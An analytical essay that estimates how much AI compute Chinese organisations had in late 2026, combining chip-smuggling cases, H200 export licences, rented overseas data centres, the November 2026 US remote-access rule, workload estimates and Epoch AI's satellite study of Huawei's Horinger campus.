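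Megaspeed's history gives grounds for suspicion. Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned sales to companies headquartered in China and four days after a new Singaporean entity became Megaspeed's owner. McGuire notes that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips.

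But chips missing from an inventory were not necessarily smuggled. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that data centres often keep new computers in their boxes for weeks or months. He added that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

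Indonesian police later raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips, and found empty server racks but no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*). An honest census would be better evidence than anything published so far.

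If all the missing chips are in China, they make up about 6% of the compute there. If they are still in Malaysia and Alibaba or another Chinese company rents them, they count as compute abroad, but Chinese organisations can use them in either case.

### What the December hearing added

Huang conceded at the hearing that smuggling happens, but he blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, AP reports. The senators questioned him at length about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and also pressed him on how many chips the company had received. Huang did not give the number, which McGuire considers the most important thing the hearings could have established.

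The testimony therefore makes it harder to argue that smuggling is negligible, but it gives no reason to change either estimate, because both were already based on the assumption that smuggling was large.

Individual seizures don't help much in estimating the total either. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to AP's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That shipment would have held a few hundred chips at most. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions a larger case, over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips, or 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025.

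### Combining the ranges

The low ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges add up to 1.15 million H100e, and the high ends to 3.0 million. This range is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if every channel were at the same extreme.

If the errors are independent, a better method is to square the distance from each central figure to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. For the upper end, the distances are 107,000 for legal imports, 893,000 for smuggling and 196,000 for Chinese-made chips. They combine to about 920,000, which gives an upper limit of 2.7 million. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 1.4 million.

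ChinaTalk's smuggling range has the same flaw, because its low end is the sum of the low estimates for 2024 and 2025 and its high end is the sum of the high ones. A proper calculation would narrow the range and bring the upper limit for the whole country below 2.7 million.

Smuggling causes most of the uncertainty at the top of the range, while the speed and number of Chinese-made chips matter more at the bottom. Research on smuggling would therefore help show whether China could have much more compute than 1.8 million H100e, and tests of Huawei's chips would help show whether it has much less.

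### H200 licences and deliveries in 2026

ChinaTalk's count leaves out Nvidia's H200 because Chinese orders for it were still unresolved in April 2026. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, and the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews in January.

From December 2025 to May 2026 the department approved the export of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to licensing records described in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals covered H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. An H200 equals about one H100e, so if all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added almost as much compute as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count.

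In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments of Nvidia H200s to China. This was partly because of Washington's conditions, but Beijing had also been blocking imports. Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. By August Beijing had loosened its block enough for ByteDance and Tencent to take deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

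Nvidia has not published the number of chips delivered, but its revenue gives a rough upper limit. It sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The number in mainland China would be lower if the revenue includes other equipment or if some of the chips are in Hong Kong. So roughly a tenth of the licensed chips arrived, and they added at most about 5% to the compute in mainland China.

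IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That share is hard to explain, because hardly any H200s had arrived by then, and in an August filing Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of the market. IDC may have counted old stock or chips from unofficial dealers. If many of these chips were smuggled in 2026, they are missing from both ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals.

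### Plans that look like deliveries

Reuters found further signs of demand when it reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures in November 2026. The projects and agreements involved restricted Nvidia chips and had a combined value of over 23 billion yuan, or more than $3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects reliant* (2026). (The $3.9 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

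That sum can't be reliably converted into chips and added to the total. Three billion dollars would buy 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, but only 60,000 to 80,000 at black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times as high. Much of the money is for buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only plans. Thousands of Nvidia chips were expected to be installed at one site in Gansu province before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived.

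An earlier case shows how planned purchases can be mistaken for deliveries. In late 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres that were to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* implies that the chips had already been obtained, but the article reports only that the companies aimed to acquire them. An analyst who trusted the headline would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling by a quarter. Analysts can catch this error by looking for evidence that someone has the chips, such as a completed contract, an inspection or a working service.

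Procurement records can also undercount restricted chips. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that buyers often hide such chips inside large orders for many products. The contracts are good evidence of who buys restricted chips, but not of the size of the trade, which probably runs to hundreds of thousands of chips.

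### Double counting and broken chips

Several sources can count the same chip. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in China between April and July 2025, and some of those chips were probably in Supermicro servers that also appear in the indictment. Epoch AI treats its two estimates as measurements of the same flow. Adding them would give 1.2 million H100e of smuggled chips, almost double its actual figure.

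Megaspeed's chips could also be counted twice, once as smuggled into China and once as rented in Malaysia. The safest precaution is to record the supplier, date and final location of every large batch, because two entries with the same supplier and overlapping dates may well be the same batch.

ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have failed. Even if all the old A100s and A800s that China bought legally had failed, the total would fall by only about 100,000 H100e, or 6%. Smuggled chips are a greater concern, because Nvidia won't service them and nobody knows how well other engineers can repair them. If a third of them had failed, the total would fall by about 150,000 H100e.

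### A total for late 2026

ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million H100e can be roughly updated to the end of October 2026 by assuming that production and smuggling continued at their earlier rates for ten months.

| Item | Using ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate | Using Epoch AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | 1.82 million | 2.03 million |
| Licensed H200s | 0.09 million | 0.09 million |
| Chinese-made chips, at 450,000 H100e a year | 0.38 million | 0.38 million |
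| Smuggled chips, at the 2025 rate | 0.26 million | 0.40 million |
| Total at the end of October 2026 | 2.5 million | 2.9 million |

The figure for Chinese-made chips spreads ChinaTalk's 904,000 H100e over two years, so it is too low if production has been growing. The figure for smuggling may be too high. Supermicro's alleged scheme has ended, and by July Nvidia had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). Since 16 November the United States has also required licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which smugglers could previously use as transit points without a licence.

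## Adding the compute that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies also train and run models on chips in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, American rules allowed this as long as somebody else owned the chips. Rented compute is the least certain part of China's total. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

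### Why Chinese firms rent

Some companies build or lease whole data centres for a Chinese customer. One such cluster, in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate. It involves Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank.

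Other Chinese firms rent some of a cloud company's chips. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, or $80,000 per chip. Together, the chips provide about 37,500 H100e of compute.

Tencent would have needed a US licence to buy those chips and put them in Japan. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed one to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Renting was different, because supplying computing capacity over a network did not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*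 (2026).

King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that a Chinese company could rent as many of Nvidia's Blackwell or older H200 chips as it could pay for, even though it could not buy Blackwell chips at all and H200 licences were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer.

### Estimating the total

ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, as it did for smuggling. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, narrow for the few with confirmed chip counts and wide for the Johor cluster. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

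King instead looked for a minimum and a maximum, and got 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The maximum comes from subtraction:

1. Start with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Take away chips sold to China and to companies that do not rent them out. About 16 million remain.
3. Take away what the American frontier laboratories use at cloud companies. About 11 million remain.
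4. Sort through the smaller buyers, which brings the figure down to about 9 million.

Nine million is therefore roughly the size of the world's rental market outside the big American laboratories. China could use all of it only if the cloud companies had no other customers. King thinks the true number is probably close to the minimum, and no evidence supports the midpoint of the two bounds, 4.8 million.

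That minimum is based on journalists' reports of particular rentals. The two deals with a published chip count, Tencent's in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia, are small. INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 Blackwells, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Together the two deals come to about 43,000 H100e, or 6% of 670,000. Most of the compute must be at larger sites whose size is less certain, probably in Malaysia, where Megaspeed alone had 86,000 chips that inspectors could find. The minimum leaves out rentals that journalists haven't found, but it could be too high if some of the reported chips are still on order.

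*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Chinese hyperscalers will lease about 4 gigawatts of overseas data-centre capacity in 2029, double the amount in 2026. This implies that they lease about 2 gigawatts now. If chips draw half of that power and are all H100s, a rough estimate is that the sites hold 1.4 million H100e. The real figure would be lower if many of the buildings are unfinished or contain ordinary servers, and higher if most of the chips are Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt. The estimate also excludes the hundreds of thousands of chips that, according to the same study, Chinese firms rent from Western clouds.

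The other check scales up from the compute that Chinese companies rent in the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that American data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to compute (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Most of that is ByteDance's, and the group expects the company to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 150,000 H100e. If this makes up most of the 13% share, the worldwide total is at least 1.15 million H100e.

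| Estimate | Date | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| King, minimum | May 2026 | 0.67 |
| ChinaTalk, median | April 2026 | 1.03 |
| Worked back from the American share in Rogelberg | end of 2026 | at least 1.15 |
| Converted from the leased power in Everlyn and colleagues | 2026 | about 1.4 if all H100s |
| King, maximum | May 2026 | 9 |

About 1 million H100e is a reasonable central estimate for 2026, though it may be somewhat low by the end of the year. The American part is especially uncertain. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000 chips. Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that China's spending on compute in American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At Tencent's price, $20 billion would rent 250,000 B200s, which is above the top of the ByteDance range. Either the spending covers much more than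 chips or the American share is larger than 13%.

The percentage that rentals add depends on the estimate of China's own compute. King writes that rentals could be raising China's compute by more than 60%, which implies that China has at most 1.1 million H100e of its own, close to the narrow count that leaves out smuggled chips. Measured against ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million for the mainland, the same 670,000 H100e of rentals adds 37%.

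### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, so a search for "AI chips" will miss most of it.

The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies based in China a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also applies when the customers are subsidiaries of Chinese companies, or companies from Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence.

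"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 300 B200s. That is enough for experiments and small models but far too little for a frontier training run.

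A provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. Unconnected sites count separately, but Chinese companies would need about 1,300 of them, each just under the threshold, to keep using a million H100e.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, even if the customer isn't Chinese. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Oracle could therefore ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without a country licence, but it would need a licence under the main provision if ByteDance was going to use more than the threshold.

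Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is unclear how much rented compute Chinese companies will lose then. McGuire describes the rule as a prohibition on renting large quantities of chips, but under the text the government will review applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. A provider that doesn't need more American chips may also care little about future restrictions. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's assertions about whether some earlier deals were legal are "contestable", which could lead to court cases.

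There are other gaps:

- Data centres in the United States are outside the rule, so ByteDance can go on renting there.
- Chinese firms can still buy AI chips inside the United States. McGuire notes that Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed.
- "Commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show to shoppers and social media users, need no licence. ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a given chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

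### Making cloud companies identify their customers

A supplier needs a licence only if it knows who will use the chips, so enforcement depends on providers checking their customers. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to make such checks, a duty banks call "know your customer", and in April 2026 ChinaTalk was still urging the government to adopt the requirement. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a Chinese-headquartered customer wanted cloud services to train certain advanced models. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repealed it.

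The new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, which should make it harder to rent through a shell company. It won't necessarily produce a better estimate, because providers don't have to publish how much their customers use. The monthly reports may help officials count the chips that American companies have in the five countries, but a list of shipments doesn't show who rents the chips afterwards.

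### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk counts the million H100e but doubts they are much use for large training runs, because of latency, the delay before a signal arrives. A reader correctly replied under the article that latency between China and a foreign data centre should not be a barrier to training, and added that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad probably matter more.

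An engineer in Beijing can control a training run in Johor, about 4,500 kilometres away, without slowing it down, because the chips that must constantly exchange data are all inside the same data centre. The distance only delays the engineer's commands and the replies to them. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 22 milliseconds to travel that far, so a command and its reply take at least 45 milliseconds, and perhaps 100 on a real route.

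The files that do have to cross the border are large, but they cross rarely, and sending them takes little time compared with a training run that lasts weeks. Suppose a developer has a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and trains a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, on 80 terabytes of text. Sending the text abroad takes about 18 hours, and bringing the finished model home takes 27 minutes.

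Distance would be a serious problem if the developer split one run between Johor and a site in China. Exchanging a full set of adjustments over the same connection would add 27 minutes to each step, which should take only seconds. The main difficulty would be the connection's capacity rather than its latency. So a developer should keep each run in one place, and the size of the largest overseas cluster matters more than the total of a million H100e.

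What Chinese companies have done also contradicts ChinaTalk. Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

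Data rules only partly limit how Chinese companies can use compute abroad. A company that can't send its Chinese users' conversations abroad can't train on them there or easily serve those users from there. But it can still train a model abroad on public text, then bring it home and run it for Chinese customers on chips in China.

### Whether rented compute is China's

Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, Rogelberg reports. That is nearly right for a company training a commercial model. Rented chips may be better, because they are often Blackwells, which the company could not legally buy.

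Chinese companies have less control over the chips they rent abroad, because a foreign government or a supplier can cut off access. Both had begun to try by November 2026. A week before the American rule came out, Nvidia's cloud partners were already facing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. But after a cut-off, a developer would still have any model it had already trained and copied back to China.

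The need for secrecy also limits China's use of compute abroad. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States. An army would have even more reason to worry, and an American-owned data centre in Malaysia may not seem much safer than one in the United States. Still, at least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

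How much to count depends on the question:

| Question | Overseas compute to include |
|---|---|
| What could Chinese developers use in late 2026? | All of it, about 1 million H100e |
| What can they rely on after 17 February 2027? | Only licensed, exempt or American-based capacity, and sites under the threshold |
| What could the Chinese state use in a war or for secret work? | Almost none |

For late 2026, adding the 1 million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad to the 2.5 to 2.9 million in mainland China gives 3.5 to 3.9 million available to Chinese organisations. ChinaTalk's full range for rentals widens this to 3.1 to 4.7 million. A comparison with an American total should count each chip only once. Counting by owner puts a chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents in the American total, while counting by user puts it in the Chinese one.

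## Checking the count against workloads and satellite images

If Chinese organisations have 3.5 to 3.9 million H100e, most of those chips must be running workloads and giving off heat. Analysts can therefore check the total without counting sales. ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI services need, and Epoch AI has begun using satellite images to estimate how much individual sites hold.

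### Working back from what the chips do

The ChinaTalk writer who estimated demand did not see a colleague's count of chips until both had finished. The estimate has four steps:

1. Add up the chips that would have to run continuously to serve all of China's inference. This gives 237,000 H100e.
2. Divide by 55%, because chips that serve users have quiet hours at night, wait for memory and need spare capacity for busy periods. This gives 431,000.
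3. Add 128,000 for training. The total is about 558,000, the fewest chips that could do the work.
4. Divide by 20%, ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of all China's chips that are working at a given moment. This gives 2.8 million.

That is almost exactly what the colleague found by counting chips, including rented ones.

The largest part of the 237,000 is about 50,000 H100e for businesses that connect their own software to a model. ChinaTalk based this figure on American usage. OpenAI has disclosed that around 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 each use more than 10 billion, for a total of at least 290 trillion a year. If one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, these customers need about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk added rough guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, then assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American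 ones.

ChinaTalk is least confident about the 45,000 H100e it allows for surveillance, industrial systems and uses close to the military. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and there is almost no public evidence of military use. To reach its final total, ChinaTalk divides its inference figures by 55% and then by 20%, which multiplies any error in them by about nine. Doubling the 45,000 would add about 410,000 H100e to the total.

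To estimate training demand, ChinaTalk started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, because it believes Chinese developers understate their compute. It then allowed for several runs a year at each of five large companies, plus smaller laboratories, state bodies, video models and failed experiments. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 70 V3 runs at the raised figure. If each chip trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so this training needs about 128,000 H100e.

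### The last division

ChinaTalk gives 10% to 30% as the plausible range for the share of chips working at a given moment. The value chosen within that range affects the chip count more than all the detailed estimates of chatbot and camera workloads.

| Share of all chips working | Total by ChinaTalk's method | Total if idle chips are counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
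| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

The match with the chip count is weak evidence, because any count between 1.9 and 5.6 million would have matched. ChinaTalk also warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The right-hand column corrects what looks like a mistake in ChinaTalk's calculation. ChinaTalk defines its central estimate of 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at any given moment. About 271,000 chips are in use, with 237,000 on inference and a yearly average of about 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives a total of 1.4 million. ChinaTalk instead divides 558,000, which includes the idle chips it added in the second and third steps. Its total of 2.8 million implies that fewer than 10% of China's chips are in use at any moment, less than half its own estimate.

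The calculation would be right if the 20% meant the share of China's chips that have reached a working data centre. But that share would be far below the roughly 80% of chips sold worldwide that Epoch AI guesses were running at the end of 2025.

### Testing the estimate against official token figures

Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). A reader commenting on ChinaTalk pointed out that this would take 7.3 million H100e, which is correct at ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. That total is 31 times ChinaTalk's figure for all inference and exceeds the top of its range for chip supply, 4.8 million.

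The rate of 0.8 million tokens per hour for each H100e is probably the main problem, and ChinaTalk does not apply it consistently. It estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e, which works out at 12.5 million tokens per hour for each H100e. At 0.8 million, the same users would need more than 15,000 H100e.

A single rate can't be right for every kind of token, because some take far less computation than others. A chip can process the tokens in a user's question or document together, which takes much less time per token than producing an answer. An AI agent sends the same long instructions at each step of a task, and a provider can store the results of processing them instead of repeating the computation. If the official figure includes all those tokens, as such counts often do, the average token may take very little computation.

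| Tokens per H100e per hour | H100e needed for 140 trillion a day (March) | For 175 trillion (June, official) | For 500 trillion (June, wider count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million (ChinaTalk's rate for businesses) | 7.3 million | 9.1 million | 26 million |
| 12.5 million (implied by its figure for casual users) | 0.47 million | 0.58 million | 1.7 million |
| 25 million (needed to fit its 237,000 H100e) | 0.23 million | 0.29 million | 0.83 million |

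The figure of 26 million is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so the lowest rate can't be right for the wider count. But ChinaTalk can't just switch to the highest rate, because its estimate for businesses depends on the lower one. At 25 million tokens an hour, OpenAI's business customers would need about 1,300 H100e instead of 41,000. The token figures show that the workload estimate needs rebuilding, but finding the right total would require a measured rate.

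The two June figures for daily token use also have different definitions. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) describes 175 trillion as the officially monitored core and 500 trillion as a broader estimate. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported the larger figure. The official series grew 25% in three months, from 140 trillion in March, but comparing that March figure with the broader June estimate would suggest growth of more than 250%.

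### What satellites show at Horinger

For Epoch AI's study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and used them to estimate the campus's power, then its chips, and then its compute. Each step can introduce a different kind of error.

Cottier and Bye had to decide which buildings contain AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers. AI servers often use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so they need far more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the northern zone, leaving four finished buildings. This test can miss AI chips at other sites. For example, Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of them with no obvious fans outside, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

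Epoch AI's model then estimates power from the type and size of each cooling unit and the number and width of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. For the four Horinger buildings, it gives 286 megawatts of power for computers. A unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, but Epoch AI finds that 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Nebraska, the model's result almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

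Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghosts, which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording different colours. Three of the four buildings show such signs, but the fourth shows none, and a local government notice suggests that builders finished it only in September 2026. Moving fans are good evidence that a building is in use, but they don't show how many of its racks are full.

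To work out which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye compared the buildings' opening dates with Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are running. Nobody has confirmed this by seeing the chips, but it is fairly safe to assume that Huawei made them, since the site is its own.

The last step was to multiply the number of chips by the speed Huawei states for them, which satellite images can't check. The result is 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

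Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* pairs the 81,000 H100e with 170 megawatts, not 286. The lower power figure excludes the fourth building and is based on an assumed rack occupancy of about 76%, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Horinger therefore has about 476 H100e per megawatt of power in use. Applying that rate to all 286 megawatts would give 136,000 H100e, about two-thirds too many.

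### Horinger, Colossus 2 and the rest of China

Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1,475,000 H100e on 27 November 2026. That makes Horinger 5.5% of its size, down from 7% in Cottier and Bye's study, and even the top of Horinger's range is under 10%. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic and two other companies, so no single developer has all of it.

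This comparison is sound for the two sites, but it can't be extended to the countries as a whole. Horinger has only about 3% of mainland China's compute, as estimated from the chip count. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. One is a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with 108,000 H100e. If the other, Huawei's site at Wuhu, is about as large, the three together hold 10% to 12% of the estimated mainland total. So if the count is right, the great majority of China's AI chips are in smaller sites or in large ones that analysts have missed.

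The Ulanqab figure is also less certain than Horinger's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance only as a possible owner and assumes that each building began running three months after construction finished. It also assumes that the chips are Ascend 910Cs. If they were Nvidia H20s drawing the same power, the site would have about a third as much compute.

Official figures for the region give these estimates some support. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If that is AI compute at 16-bit precision, as the national figure is, it equals about 370,000 H100e. Horinger and the Ulanqab campus would then account for half of it, which is plausible for two of the country's largest sites.

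In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, which Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called China's largest. At Horinger's rate, 2 gigawatts would power about 950,000 H100e, more than twice the compute of the whole region, so most of that capacity must still have been only planned.

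Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to decide what was in the Horinger buildings, so the campus can't serve as an independent test of those sales. They note that it would have used about 11% of all 910Cs sold, which they find believable. The same estimates are more recent than ChinaTalk's count, with Epoch AI now putting 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, compared with 650,000 in ChinaTalk's total. The extra 257,000 chips add about 195,000 H100e. If Huawei sold most of them in early 2026, Chinese production is growing, and the total of 2.5 to 2.9 million for the mainland is somewhat low.

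### Empty halls, idle chips and clusters on paper

Reports that China's data centres are empty can mean several things, with different consequences for the count.

Vacant halls have power and cooling but no chips, so they don't affect a count of chips, but they can badly distort an estimate based on megawatts. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centres. At Horinger's rate, that would be about 11 million H100e, roughly four times the count. But many of those buildings hold ordinary servers, and others have space to let. Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and attribute both to the industry's history of serving many small customers. The vacant halls may even help China by providing space for new chips.

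Idle chips are included in the count but do no work. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarises two Chinese investigations, reports that AI data centres offered 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and customers used 560 million of them, about a third. This share doesn't measure how hard the chips worked during those hours. The hours offered are equivalent to about 390,000 chips running around the clock, so the figure probably covers only part of the country.

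AIwire (2025) gives a higher estimate of waste, citing Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. That figure is an upper limit and applies only to new facilities, so subtracting 80% from the national total would be wrong. According to TechSpot, developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024.

An Lin of Alibaba Cloud distinguished between "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips, which were spread over several cities, and "pseudo" clusters, whose chips were in one building but worked on separate models. Only a "true" cluster could train one model on all 10,000 chips. The chips in a fake cluster still count towards the national total, and they can run finished models because a single server can often hold one.

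### From surplus to shortage

The 2024 surplus arose partly because companies and local governments had bought chips in the hope of easy profits, often without engineers who could link them and keep them running. ChinaTalk also reports that demand fell as many firms that had rushed to build their own models in 2023 gave up. Location contributed too, since many data centres in western China lacked fast fibre links, skilled staff and local customers, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

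Technical experts quoted in the Chinese reports expected the surplus to end around mid-2025, and by 2026 there were clear signs of shortage. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad, which it would be unlikely to do if it had unsold chips.

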